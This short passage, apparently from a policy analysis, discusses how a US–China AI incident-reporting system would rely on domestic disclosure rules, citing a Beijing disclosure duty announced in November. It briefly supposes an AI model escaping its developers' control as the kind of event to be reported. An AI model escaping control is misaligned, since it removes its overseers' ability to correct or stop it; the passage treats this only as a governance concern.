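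Even a modest reporting system would depend on domestic rules. A Chinese official could warn Washington about an escaped model only if the developer had told the authorities. The disclosure duty Beijing announced in November could provide that information once regulators settle its details.
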